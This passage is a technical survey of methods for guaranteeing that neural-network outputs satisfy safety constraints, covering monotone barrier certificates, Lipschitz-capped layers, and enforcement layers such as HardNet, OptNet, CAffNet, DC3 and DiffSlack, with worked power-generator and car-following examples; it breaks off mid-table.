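*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a monotone network to prove that a whole system stays safe. The network is trained to compute a *barrier certificate*, a function that is below a threshold at every permitted starting state and above it at every unsafe one. If no step of the system can take the function from below the threshold to above it, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

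Checking this condition normally means examining an enormous number of states. Alavi and colleagues can instead divide the states into boxes and check only the boundaries, provided that the system is also monotone and that any state above an unsafe state is unsafe. Traffic is monotone, for example, if more cars on a road now never mean fewer cars later. If the certificate stays below the threshold after a step from the highest corner of a box, it also stays below the threshold after a step from any other state in the box.

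Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The structure guarantees that the certificate is monotone, but the proof holds only if the system itself is also monotone, which they assume.

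### Layers that cap sensitivity

A prediction that swings wildly after a small sensor error can be dangerous even if it stays within its limits. Engineers can prevent such swings by capping the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is 2 and a sensor error moves the input by 5 mg/dL, the prediction moves by at most 10 mg/dL.

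*LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. An upper bound is much easier to compute. If one layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together can stretch it by at most a factor of 6. The stretch factor of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and that of a ReLU is 1.

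This product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a factor of 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Many designs therefore use *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths, so each linear layer has a factor of exactly 1 in every direction.

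A penalty can push the weights towards such matrices. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe an early version that adds

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2$$

to the loss for each weight matrix $W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term is zero only if $W$ is orthogonal. As with other penalties, training may stop slightly short of this. Small excesses also multiply. If each of 32 layers has a factor of 1.05 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network is 4.8. Engineers can still measure the layers after training and calculate a valid bound, but they can't fix it in advance.

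A network can make violations impossible by computing each weight matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives a permitted result. One formula divides the matrix by its largest singular value. Another is $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$. In two dimensions, the result is always a rotation, and training only chooses the angle. Another approach starts with orthogonal matrices and adjusts each gradient step so that they stay orthogonal.

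Capping a classifier's sensitivity at $L$ also gives a safe distance around each input. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin $m$, no change to the input with Euclidean length less than $m/(L\sqrt{2})$ can alter the answer. For example, a margin of 1.4 and a cap of 1 give a safe distance of 0.99. This doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout its neighbourhood.

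Standard attention layers, which are central to most language models, have no such cap. They multiply the input by itself, so the result, like $x^2$, gets steeper without limit as the input grows. This was one reason sensitivity-limited networks stayed small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced attention with a much simpler operation that shifts parts of the image data sideways. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it can't enlarge a change in the input. The paper scaled this design to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

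They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its answer is guaranteed to stay the same after any change to the image up to a given size.

| Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier network without extra data, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
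| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

These changes are small. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change of 36/255 could alter one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, and a change spread over the whole image would have to be much fainter. An earlier network with 86 million parameters also reached 40.7% for the smaller change when its training included extra generated images. The gain there is therefore modest for such a large increase in scale, though it is more substantial for the larger change.

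Hu and colleagues approximate the matrix exponential to save time, so even with this structure the matrices gradually drift away from exact orthogonality. They correct this by replacing every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

### Regions with corners

Some constraints tie several outputs together, so separate limits on each one are not enough. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, propose ConstraintNet for regions with corners, such as triangles. The network produces one raw number $r_i$ for each corner $v_i$. Softmax turns these numbers into shares $p_i$, and the prediction is the weighted average

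$$y = \sum_i p_i\, v_i.$$

For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the earlier shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give the point (2.45, 0.90). An average of points in a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, stays in that region if the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The prediction can get arbitrarily close to a corner but can't reach it. With only two corners, the formula reduces to the scaled sigmoid.

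The corners can change with every input. Brosowsky and colleagues also feed the corners' positions into the network, so that the shares can depend on them. They demonstrate the idea by locating the eyes and nose in photographs, with the rules that both eyes are above the nose and the left eye is to the left of the right eye. The heights of the three points must then lie in a pyramid with five corners.

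Brosowsky's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, reports a mean squared error of 9.70 for this network and 17.42 for one without constraints. The constrained network also received a box showing roughly where the face was, which probably explains much of the gap. A network that received the same boxes but moved its predictions to the nearest permitted point had an error of 10.44.

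### A controller that keeps its distance

The 2020 paper also proposed using ConstraintNet to control the acceleration of a car following another vehicle, but gave no results for this use. The thesis tests this controller in simulation and takes the controller's limits from *responsibility-sensitive safety*, a formal rule for safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017.

The rule assumes a reasonable worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for a short response time before braking. The safe distance is the difference between their stopping distances, or zero if that difference is negative:

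$$d = \max\left(0,\; v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

Here $v$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. Brosowsky uses a response time $\rho$ of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration $a$ of 3 m/s² during that time, and braking rates of 7 m/s² for the rear car ($b$) and 8 m/s² for the front car ($b_f$). If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car travels 86.25 metres before stopping and the front car 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is 30 metres.

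At or below this distance, the controller has to request full braking, an acceleration of −7 m/s². To avoid a sudden jolt, Brosowsky adds an upper limit on acceleration that tightens gradually as the gap shrinks. At 30 m/s, this limit is the full 3 m/s² for gaps of about 68 metres or more, and it falls to zero at about 48 metres, where the car may not accelerate.

An industry standard sets the lower limit, which is −3.5 m/s² at this speed. With a gap of 48 metres, the requested acceleration therefore lies between −3.5 and 0 m/s². If the network's raw outputs give the upper limit a share of 0.69, the requested acceleration is about −1.1 m/s². When the safety rule requires harder braking than the standard allows, the safety rule takes precedence.

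Brosowsky trained the controllers by trial and error for the equivalent of almost 28 hours of driving. The reward favoured a two-second gap and a comfortable ride. For each version, he trained six controllers and tested each on 100 drives of up to five minutes:

| Controller | Crash rate | Mean error in the time gap |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in limits | 7% | 1.29 s |
| Clipping after the network | 0% | 0.52 s |
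| Clipping as the network's last layer | 0% | 0.82 s |
| ConstraintNet | 0% | 0.52 s |

All three versions with limits avoided every crash, so the safety came from the limits and not from ConstraintNet's way of enforcing them. Simply clipping the network's output kept the time gap just as accurately. ConstraintNet's advantage was that it learned faster and more steadily than the others.

The crash rate of zero also depends on the simulator. When another car cuts in, the simulator always places it beyond the safe distance. On a real motorway, a driver may cut in much closer, and even the full braking that the rule then requires may not prevent a collision.

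## How can a layer enforce several limits that change with the input?

The car controller had only one output, so clipping could enforce its limits even though they changed with the gap and the speeds. Clipping is not enough when one limit covers several outputs together. Suppose two generators feed the same power line, and a network predicts how much each should produce. The line can carry less power on a hot day, so the limit on the generators' total depends on the temperature, which is one of the network's inputs.

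An *enforcement layer* takes the network's raw outputs and the limits for the current input, and returns outputs that meet those limits. Most use some form of *projection*, which moves a point from outside the feasible set to a point in it, usually the nearest.

### One linear limit

A linear limit has the form $a^\top y \le b$, which caps a weighted sum of the outputs $y$. The coefficients $a$ and the cap $b$ can both depend on the input. If the raw output is $f$, the nearest point that meets the limit is

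$$y = f - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max(0,\; a^\top f - b).$$

The maximum in this formula is the violation. If it is zero, the layer leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves the output at right angles to the boundary, just far enough to reach it.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the first of two outputs must be at least $x$ times the second, where $x$ is the input. At $x = 1$, the coefficients are $a = [-1, 1]$ and the cap is 0. A raw output of $[3, 5]$ gives $-3 + 5 = 2$, which exceeds the cap by 2. Since $\|a\|^2$ is also 2, the layer subtracts $[-1, 1]$ once and returns $[4, 4]$.

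At $x = 2$, the same raw output becomes $[4.4, 2.2]$. At $x = 0.5$, it does not change, because 3 is already more than half of 5. The layer only has to recompute $a$ and $b$ for each input. The formula works for any raw output, so the limit holds for every setting of the network's weights.

### Why several limits are harder

Suppose the line can carry 60 megawatts today and the first generator cannot run below 30. The network's raw outputs are 40 and 50, a total of 90. Projecting onto the line limit alone lowers both outputs by 15, to (25, 35), which puts the first generator below its minimum. Raising it back to 30 brings the total to 65. Repeating both steps gives (30, 32.5), then (30, 31.25). Each repetition halves the excess over the line limit but never removes it entirely.

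These points approach (30, 30), which is the nearest feasible point to the raw output. At this point the first generator is exactly at its minimum, although the raw output was 10 megawatts above it. The limits that the raw output breaks therefore don't reveal which limits will matter at the solution. In general, the layer has to solve

$$\min_z \|z - f\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az \le b,$$

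where each row of the matrix $A$ holds the coefficients of one limit. With more than one limit, this problem usually has no simple formula for its solution. Min and Azizan point out that training would have to solve it afresh for every example, and again whenever the weights change.

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, showed that this is feasible for problems of moderate size. Their layer contains a solver for *quadratic programs*, which minimise a quadratic function subject to linear equations and limits:

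$$\min_z \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az = b,\; Gz \le h.$$

Every matrix and vector here can depend on the previous layer. If $Q$ is the identity matrix and $q = -f$, the solution is the feasible point nearest to $f$. The solver uses an interior-point method, which repeatedly reduces the errors until the solution is exact to numerical precision.

Gradient descent also requires calculating how the solution changes when the raw output or a limit changes. Amos and Kolter differentiate the conditions that hold at the solution, which gives a system of linear equations for this change. For a projection, one condition is that the pull towards the raw output balances the push from the limits, where the Lagrange multipliers measure the strength of the push. Another is that each limit is either exactly met or has a multiplier of zero. In the generator example, raising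 the line limit by 1 megawatt moves the solution from (30, 30) to (30, 31).

The solver has already done most of the computation for this linear system, so the gradient takes little extra time. Finding the solution is slow because the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of variables or limits. In 2017, Amos and Kolter put the practical maximum at about 1,000 variables, and well below that for real-time use.

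An OptNet layer can also learn its constraints. In one test, Amos and Kolter gave it 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles with their solutions but not the rules, and it learned most of the rules. The learned constraints may be wrong, and the layer would still enforce them, so engineers who need a safety guarantee have to set the constraints themselves.

### Clipping every limited quantity at once

Min and Azizan found a way to enforce many linear limits without a solver. They write the limits as $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$, so each row of $A$ defines a quantity with a lower and an upper limit. A missing limit becomes infinite, and an equation has two equal limits. The layer computes

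$$y = f + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\, b^l - Af) - \max(0,\, Af - b^u)\big],$$

where $A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $A$. It converts a desired change in the limited quantities into the smallest change in the outputs that achieves it.

In the generator example, the limited quantities are the first generator's output and the total, so $A$ has the rows $[1, 0]$ and $[1, 1]$. The calculation has four steps:

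1. Multiplying $A$ by the raw output (40, 50) gives the limited quantities, 40 and 90.
2. The first quantity is above its minimum of 30 and needs no change. The second exceeds its maximum of 60, so it has to fall by 30.
3. The pseudoinverse converts the desired changes (0, −30) into output changes, which here are also (0, −30).
4. Adding these to the raw output gives (40, 20), which meets both limits.

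The formula works because $AA^{+}$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the formula by $A$ therefore shows that each limited quantity changes by exactly the amount in the brackets. The layer clips each out-of-range quantity to its own range and leaves the others unchanged. It moves the output parallel to the boundary of every limit that the raw output already meets, so correcting one violation cannot cause another.

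The layer does not always return the nearest feasible point. It moved the raw output by 30 megawatts to (40, 20), although the feasible point (30, 30) is only 22.4 megawatts away. With a single limit, the formula still gives the nearest point.

The guarantee assumes that, for every input, at least one output meets all the limits, and that the rows of $A$ are independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. For a network with $n$ outputs, $A$ can have at most $n$ independent rows. Each row can have both a lower and an upper limit, so the layer can enforce up to $2n$ limits. When the rows are independent, the outputs can produce any combination of row values, so a feasible output exists as long as no lower limit exceeds the corresponding upper limit.

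Ordinary problems often violate the independence assumption. Suppose the second generator has a minimum of 10 megawatts. There are now three rows for two outputs, and the row for the total is the sum of the other two, so the matrix $AA^\top$ no longer has an inverse. For the raw output (40, 50), the layer would have to lower the total by 30 without changing either generator, which is impossible. A more general pseudoinverse still gives a compromise, (30, 40), but its total exceeds the line limit by 10.

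Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, object that this assumption excludes a wide range of realistic problems. In a power grid where every generator has its own limits, for example, a single limit on a shared line makes the rows dependent.

### More limits than outputs

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the independence assumption by trying many small groups of limits. If the raw output meets every limit, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, for every group with no more limits than there are outputs, the layer projects the raw output onto the points where all the limits in that group hold with equality. It then discards any projected point that breaks another limit and returns the remaining point nearest to the raw output.

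With the extra minimum of 10 megawatts, the raw output (40, 50) has six candidates:

| Limits that hold with equality | Candidate | Meets all limits? | Distance from raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minimum | (30, 50) | No, the total is 80 | |
| Second minimum | (40, 10) | Yes | 40 |
| Line limit | (25, 35) | No, the first generator is too low | |
| Both minimums | (30, 10) | Yes | 41.2 |
| First minimum and line limit | (30, 30) | Yes | 22.4 |
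| Second minimum and line limit | (50, 10) | Yes | 41.2 |

The layer returns (30, 30), which is also the point that a solver would find.

The full method adds a learned term to each candidate. For a group $\gamma$ with coefficients $A_\gamma$ and limits $b_\gamma$, the candidate is

$$y_\gamma = f - A_\gamma^{+}(A_\gamma f - b_\gamma) + (I - A_\gamma^{+}A_\gamma)\,w.$$

A second network produces $w$. The matrix multiplying $w$ removes any part that would change the limited quantities in the group, so the candidate can only move along the boundary. For example, the candidate (40, 10) could move to (45, 10), which also meets every limit. A candidate at a corner, such as (30, 30), cannot move. Where it can move, training can choose a feasible point that suits the task better than the nearest one.

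Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate is feasible if any feasible output exists. A feasible set with linear limits has a smallest face, which is a corner if the set has any corners and otherwise a line or plane without edges. One of the groups defines this face, which lies entirely in the feasible set, so the candidate for that group is feasible for any value of $w$.

The main drawback is the number of groups, which can reach $2^m - 1$ for $m$ limits. In one test with five outputs, Zhao and colleagues had eleven limits, counting each of three equations as two, which gave 1,023 groups. A lighter version uses only the single limits and the groups of the largest size. In the same test, it needed 473 groups and took about 45% less time. These groups are enough for the guarantee if the feasible set has corners. But with 20 outputs and 60 limits, there are about $4 \times 10^{15}$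 groups of the largest size, so neither version could handle a large grid.

In that test, CAffNet broke no constraints, while HardNet's formula, applied outside its assumptions, broke nearly all the equations by small amounts. Another test has a single output with two upper and two lower limits. HardNet's formula fails there because it averages the corrections for the two upper limits, so an output that breaks only one of them moves only halfway back. This test is weaker evidence for CAffNet, since clipping to the tighter limit on each side would also have worked.

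The learned term can also make the output jump. The layer leaves a raw output just inside a limit unchanged, but it may move one just outside some distance along the boundary. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the layer can produce discontinuous commands, which could matter for a motor or a steering system.

No layer can satisfy limits that contradict each other. If a heatwave cut the line's capacity to 35 megawatts, the two minimums, which add up to 40, would exceed it, and CAffNet would have no candidates left. Engineers have to decide in advance what the system should do then, for example which limit it may relax or when it should shut down a generator.

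### Blending with a safe prediction

Another way to return an output to the feasible set is to move it towards a point known to be inside. RAYEN, a 2023 method that Min and Azizan describe, does this by scaling the output back along the line to a fixed interior point. This is quick and also works for some curved limits. But if the limits change with the input, the fixed point may no longer be feasible.

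Constante Flores and colleagues use a second network to produce a new safe point for each input. A *task network* makes the accurate prediction and a *safe network* makes one that always meets the limits. The final output is a blend,

$$y = (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{safe}}.$$

The layer picks the smallest $\alpha$ that meets every limit. Let $s_i$ be the room left under limit $i$, which is negative if a prediction breaks the limit. Then

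$$\alpha = \max_i \frac{-s_i^{\text{task}}}{s_i^{\text{safe}} - s_i^{\text{task}}},$$

where the maximum covers only the limits that the task network breaks. If it breaks none, $\alpha$ is zero.

Suppose the task network predicts (40, 50) and the safe network predicts (35, 15). The task prediction exceeds the line limit by 30 and the safe prediction is 10 below it, so $\alpha = 30/(10+30) = 0.75$. The blend is (36.25, 23.75), which totals exactly 60 and meets both minimums. This works for any number of limits because they are linear, so moving towards the safe point cannot break one. For equations, a closed-form projection first corrects the task prediction. Both predictions then satisfy the equations, so any blend of them does too.

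Constante Flores and colleagues choose the safe network to keep as much room as possible under the tightest limit. If it instead predicted a point on a boundary, such as (30, 30), it would have no room under the line limit. Whenever the task network broke that limit, $\alpha$ would then be 1 and the system would discard the task network's prediction.

The hard part is proving that the safe network meets the limits for every input. Finding the best safe function is intractable in general, so Constante Flores and colleagues restrict it to a linear function of the inputs, which they call a *linear decision rule*. They also assume that the coefficients and limits vary linearly with the inputs, and that all inputs lie in a known bounded set. A standard optimisation program can then find a suitable rule before the task network makes any predictions.

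A linear rule that satisfies all the limits may not exist, even if every input has a feasible output. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and one output $y$ that must be at least $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ and at most $x_1 + x_2$ and $2 - x_1 - x_2$. At the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only feasible output is 0. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. A linear function must have the same average over both pairs of opposite corners, so it cannot be 0 on one pair and 1 on the other. Engineers would discover this while fitting the safe network, before using it. The guarantee also does not cover inputs outside the assumed set, such as a temperature higher than any the engineers allowed for.

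### Correcting the output step by step

The remaining methods improve an output step by step. They can handle more kinds of constraint, but stopping after a fixed number of steps usually leaves some violation.

DC3, which solves equations for some of its outputs, corrects broken limits by gradient descent on the squared violation. In the earlier example with three generators, predictions of 180 and 150 megawatts left −30 for the third. With a step size of 0.1, one correction step gives 174, 144 and −18, which still add up to 300. The third output is −2.3 after five steps and −0.18 after ten. It never reaches zero because the steps shrink in proportion to the violation.

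Donti and colleagues used five steps for power-grid problems and ten for their other tests. On 3 of 100 grid problems, DC3's solutions cost up to 5.5% less than the true optimum, which is possible only if they break a constraint slightly.

DC3 also depends on an ordinary penalty in the training loss. On a problem with 100 outputs, the worst violation of a limit was zero to two decimal places with the penalty. When Donti and colleagues removed the penalty, the worst violation averaged 23.8, even with the ten correction steps. Without the penalty, training could improve the objective by pushing the raw outputs so far outside the feasible set that ten steps could not bring them back.

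*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) also takes repeated steps, but these are guaranteed to converge to the nearest feasible point if the feasible set is convex and satisfies a mild further condition. The layer splits a difficult set into two that are easy to project onto. For the generators, it adds a third variable $t$ for the total. One set is the plane $t = y_1 + y_2$, and the other is the box defined by $y_1 \ge 30$, $y_2 \ge 10$ and $t \le 60$. Projecting onto the plane takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box takes only clipping.

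Simply alternating between the two sets would lead to a feasible point, but not always the nearest one. Πnet uses the *Douglas–Rachford algorithm*, which keeps a running point $s$. Each round projects $s$ onto the plane to get a point $z$. It then reflects $s$ through $z$, pulls the result towards the raw output and clips it to the box to get a point $p$. Finally, it updates

$$s \leftarrow s + \omega\,(p - z),$$

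where $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 2. Once $p$ and $z$ agree, the point lies in both sets and $s$ stops changing.

The layer returns the latest point on the plane, so the equations hold whenever the algorithm stops. The limits hold only approximately, but more closely as the number of rounds grows. For training, Grontas and colleagues differentiate the condition that another round would leave the final point unchanged, instead of tracing the gradient back through every round.

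### Curved limits

Many limits are not linear. For example, if the squares of two outputs may add up to at most 25, the feasible set is a disc of radius 5. A layer can enforce this limit exactly by moving any outside point straight towards the centre until it reaches the edge. Most curved limits have no such formula. A common approach is to approximate the curve with a straight line near the current point, correct the point for that line, and repeat.

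The raw output (6, 8) is 10 from the centre. The first correction reduces this distance to 6.25, the second to 5.125 and the third to 5.0015. The violation shrinks quickly, but all three corrected points are still outside the disc.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, apply this idea to several limits at once. Repeating HardNet's formula is not enough, because it can only move parallel to the straight-line approximation of any limit already met. If that boundary actually curves, the parallel path may never reach the feasible set. Their update is

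$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (JJ^\top + \varepsilon I)^{-1}\, r(y_k),$$

where $r$ contains the violations and $J$ the slopes of all the constraints at the current point. The damping term $\varepsilon I$ lets the output move slightly towards or away from boundaries that it already respects. It also shortens the steps, and keeps the matrix invertible when there are more limits than outputs.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violations shrink towards zero if the damping is strong enough and the constraints meet several conditions. One condition is, roughly, that a small move can always reduce the violation. This condition can fail for obstacles. For example, a planned position may have to be at least 1 metre from the centre of a round obstacle. The squared distance from the centre has zero slope at the centre, so this limit cannot move a position away from there.

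In a test of the method, a simulated robot had to plan ten moves around an obstacle, a problem with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, the worst violation was 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle limit. The theorem guarantees any desired accuracy with enough steps, but these violations were still not negligible after 500.

Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, turn each limit into an equation. If a limit has the form $g(y) \le 0$, they add a *slack variable* $s$ and require

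$$g(y) + s^2 = 0.$$

Since $s^2$ is never negative, any solution has $g(y) \le 0$. For example, if the generators' total is 50 and the limit is 60, then $g = -10$ and the correct slack is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. The network predicts the slack variables along with the ordinary outputs. If these predictions are good, the limits already met need almost no correction, and the repeated straight-line steps can mainly correct the broken ones.

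The layer stops when no equation is off by more than 0.001, or after 50 steps. The proof of convergence covers only starting points close to a solution. Wang and colleagues therefore train the network with a penalty before switching on the layer, so that the layer starts from raw outputs that are nearly feasible.

They tested DiffSlack on paths for a car among eight obstacles. Each path had 40 points and 200 limits on collisions, curvature and spacing. DiffSlack found a collision-free path in 93.8% of 20,000 scenarios, compared with 82.8% for DC3 with the same maximum of 50 steps. In one of the failures they examined, moving a few points out of an obstacle bent the path too sharply and spaced the points too far apart, and the remaining steps could not correct this. In another, the network's route went through a cluster of obstacles with no way through. A feasible path existed elsewhere, but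 small corrections could not shift the path to a different route. This second kind of failure could not happen with a convex feasible set, which has no separate routes.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table applies only when each input has at least one feasible output. "In the limit" means the violation approaches zero as the number of steps grows, but may still be above zero after any fixed number of steps.

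| Method | Constraints allowed | Can they depend on the input? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | Any with a usable slope | Yes | Not at all |
| Projection onto one limit | One linear limit | Yes | Exact |
| OptNet (Amos and Kolter) | Linear equations and limits | Yes | Up to the solver's numerical precision |
| HardNet's linear layer (Min and Azizan) | Linear, with independent rows | Yes | Exact |
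| CAffNet (Zhao and colleagues) | Any number of linear limits | Yes | Exact |
| RAYEN | Linear and some curved convex limits | No | Exact |
| Blend with a safe network (Constante Flores and colleagues) | Linear | Yes, if they vary linearly with the input | Exact for inputs in the assumed set, if a safe rule exists |
| DC3 (Donti and colleagues) | Linear or curved | Yes | Equations up to a small error; limits only in the limit if all constraints are linear, otherwise not at all |
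| Πnet (Grontas and colleagues) | Convex | Yes | Equations exact; limits only in the limit |
| HardNet++ (Goertzen and colleagues) | Linear or smoothly curved | Yes | Only in the limit, under further conditions |
| DiffSlack (Wang and colleagues) | Smoothly curved limits | Yes | Up to 0.001 if the steps converge, otherwise not at all |

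## What do built-in constraints cost in accuracy, training and speed?

A network that ends in an enforcement layer might fit the data less well than an unrestricted network, because the layer can only return outputs in the feasible set. The simplest monotone networks do fit less well, because they can learn only convex functions. Layers that correct the output of an ordinary network are much less restrictive, but they can make training harder and predictions slower.

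### Can the network still represent the right function?

According to the *universal approximation theorem*, large enough ordinary neural networks can get as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Min and Azizan prove that networks with HardNet's linear layer can do the same for any continuous function that obeys the limits. As before, they assume that a feasible output always exists and that the rows of the matrix $A$ are independent, but also that $A$ changes continuously with the input.

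The proof compares the error before and after the layer. Let $t$ be the correct output, $f$ the raw output and $y$ the output of the layer. Since $t$ obeys every limit, $f$ can exceed a limit by no more than the difference between $f$ and $t$ in that limited quantity. If $f$ is close to $t$, the violations are small, and so is the correction. In symbols,

$$\|t - y\| \le \big(1 + 2\,\|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|\big)\,\|t - f\|,$$

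where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse from HardNet's formula. If the factor in brackets is 6 and the final error has to stay below 0.06, a raw network with an error below 0.01 is good enough. The ordinary theorem guarantees that one exists.

The factor is about 6.2 for the two generators, where the first must produce at least 30 megawatts and the total can't exceed 60. Suppose the correct output is (30, 30) and the raw output is (40, 30), an error of 10. The layer lowers the second generator to 20 and returns (40, 20), which increases the error to 14.1. The nearest feasible point is (35, 25), with an error of 7.1. Min and Azizan show that moving an output to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from a feasible target, so the factor for this kind of projection is 1.

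The factor can be much larger when two limits apply to nearly the same quantity. With limits on $y_1$ and on $y_1 + 0.01\,y_2$, the factor is about 400. To lower the second quantity by 1 without changing the first, the layer has to lower $y_2$ by 100.

The theorem establishes only that a good network exists and gives little information about its size. For ReLU networks, Min and Azizan show that the layers can be quite narrow. A glucose network with 14 inputs and one output would need only 15 units per layer. But there is no limit on the number of layers, and this version of the theorem concerns the average error, so large errors on rare inputs remain possible.

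The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. One obstacle is that a projection has kinks, where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) defines a substitute derivative that software can compute efficiently, and proves that Adam converges when it uses this substitute in networks with linear constraints. But with a non-convex loss, an algorithm can converge to weights that are far from the best.

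The proof also requires the correct output to obey the limits. If the upper limit is 10 and the measured value is 12, a network with this limit built in will be off by at least 2, however large it is and however much data it is trained on. This does no harm if the 12 came from a faulty sensor, but it is a permanent error if the limit is wrong.

### Lost gradients at a limit

The more practical worry is that projection can hide from the network which way to move. Take the earlier limit that the first output must be at least as large as the second, with coefficients $a = [-1, 1]$ and a cap of 0. The layer turned a raw output of [3, 5] into [4, 4]. Wherever the raw output breaks the limit, the derivative of the layer is

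$$I - \frac{a a^\top}{\|a\|^2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $[-1, 1]$ gives zero, so moving the raw output in that direction, straight towards or away from the boundary, doesn't change the final output. The loss therefore has no gradient in that direction.

Suppose the correct output is [6, 3], which is well within the limit. At [4, 4], the gradient of the squared error is [−4, 2]. Multiplying it by the layer's derivative gives [−1, −1], so gradient descent raises both raw outputs equally. The final output moves along the boundary and stops at [4.5, 4.5]. The raw output is then [3.5, 5.5], which is still outside the feasible set, and the prediction remains 2.1 away from a feasible target.

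If the network breaks as many limits as it has outputs, HardNet's layer sets the whole gradient to zero. For the generators, a raw output of (20, 50) breaks both limits, and the layer returns (30, 30) for it and for every raw output nearby.

Losing the gradient matters when the target is inside the feasible set and the raw output is outside. It does no harm when the target lies on the limit or directly beyond it, because the projected output is already as good as it can be.

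Clipping a single output loses the gradient in the same way. A scaled sigmoid's slope is never exactly zero, but it can come close. With limits of 60 and 200, the slope is 35 at a raw output of 0 and 0.006 at a raw output of 10, so the same error changes the weights about 5,500 times less.

Min and Azizan reproduced the problem with a small network and a single training example. At a step size of 0.01, training got stuck at the limit even though the target was inside it. Adding a second example fixed this, because its gradient changed weights that both examples share. Raising the step size to 0.1 also fixed it. They consider such cases rare when networks train on batches of data. As a precaution, they suggest starting with a penalty and switching on the layer later, as DiffSlack does. The penalty can pull the raw outputs into the feasible set, where the layer does not change their gradients.

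### A layer that stops short of the limit

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, by Schneider and Kuhn, takes a different approach by never mapping two raw outputs to the same point. The layer starts from a fixed *anchor* $u_0$ inside a convex feasible set and draws a line from it through the raw output $f$. If $f$ is outside the set, let $q$ be the point where the line crosses the boundary. Otherwise, let $q = f$. The layer returns

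$$y = u_0 + r\big(\|f - u_0\|^2\big)\,(q - u_0), \qquad r(\rho) = 0.05 + 0.95\,\frac{\rho}{\rho + \lambda}.$$

As the raw output moves away from the anchor, the factor $r$ rises towards 1 without reaching it, and the final output gets closer to the boundary. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the derivative, wherever it exists, never removes a direction completely. They also prove a universal approximation theorem for their layer. The theorem covers targets on the boundary because the final output can get as close to them as desired.

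The gradient that survives can still be small. Take one output with limits of −10 and 10 and an anchor at 0:

| Raw output | Clipped output (slope) | Soft-radial output, $\lambda = 1$ (slope) | Soft-radial output, $\lambda = 10$ (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (1) | 7.88 (1.01) | 6.97 (1.09) |
| 12 | 10 (0) | 9.93 (0.011) | 9.38 (0.096) |
| 20 | 10 (0) | 9.98 (0.002) | 9.77 (0.023) |

A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the gradient outside the limits, but it makes predictions near the limits harder to reach. With $\lambda = 10$, the raw output must be about 31 to produce a prediction of 9.9. This is awkward when the best answer lies exactly on a limit.

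Schneider and Kuhn compared their layer with RAYEN, which also moves outputs towards an inner point but stops at the boundary, and with projection to the nearest feasible point. Four of their tests gave quite different rankings:

| Task | Soft-radial | RAYEN | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in 11 funds: return relative to risk (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Sending taxis to 150 zones: share of demand served | 84% | 84% | 72% |
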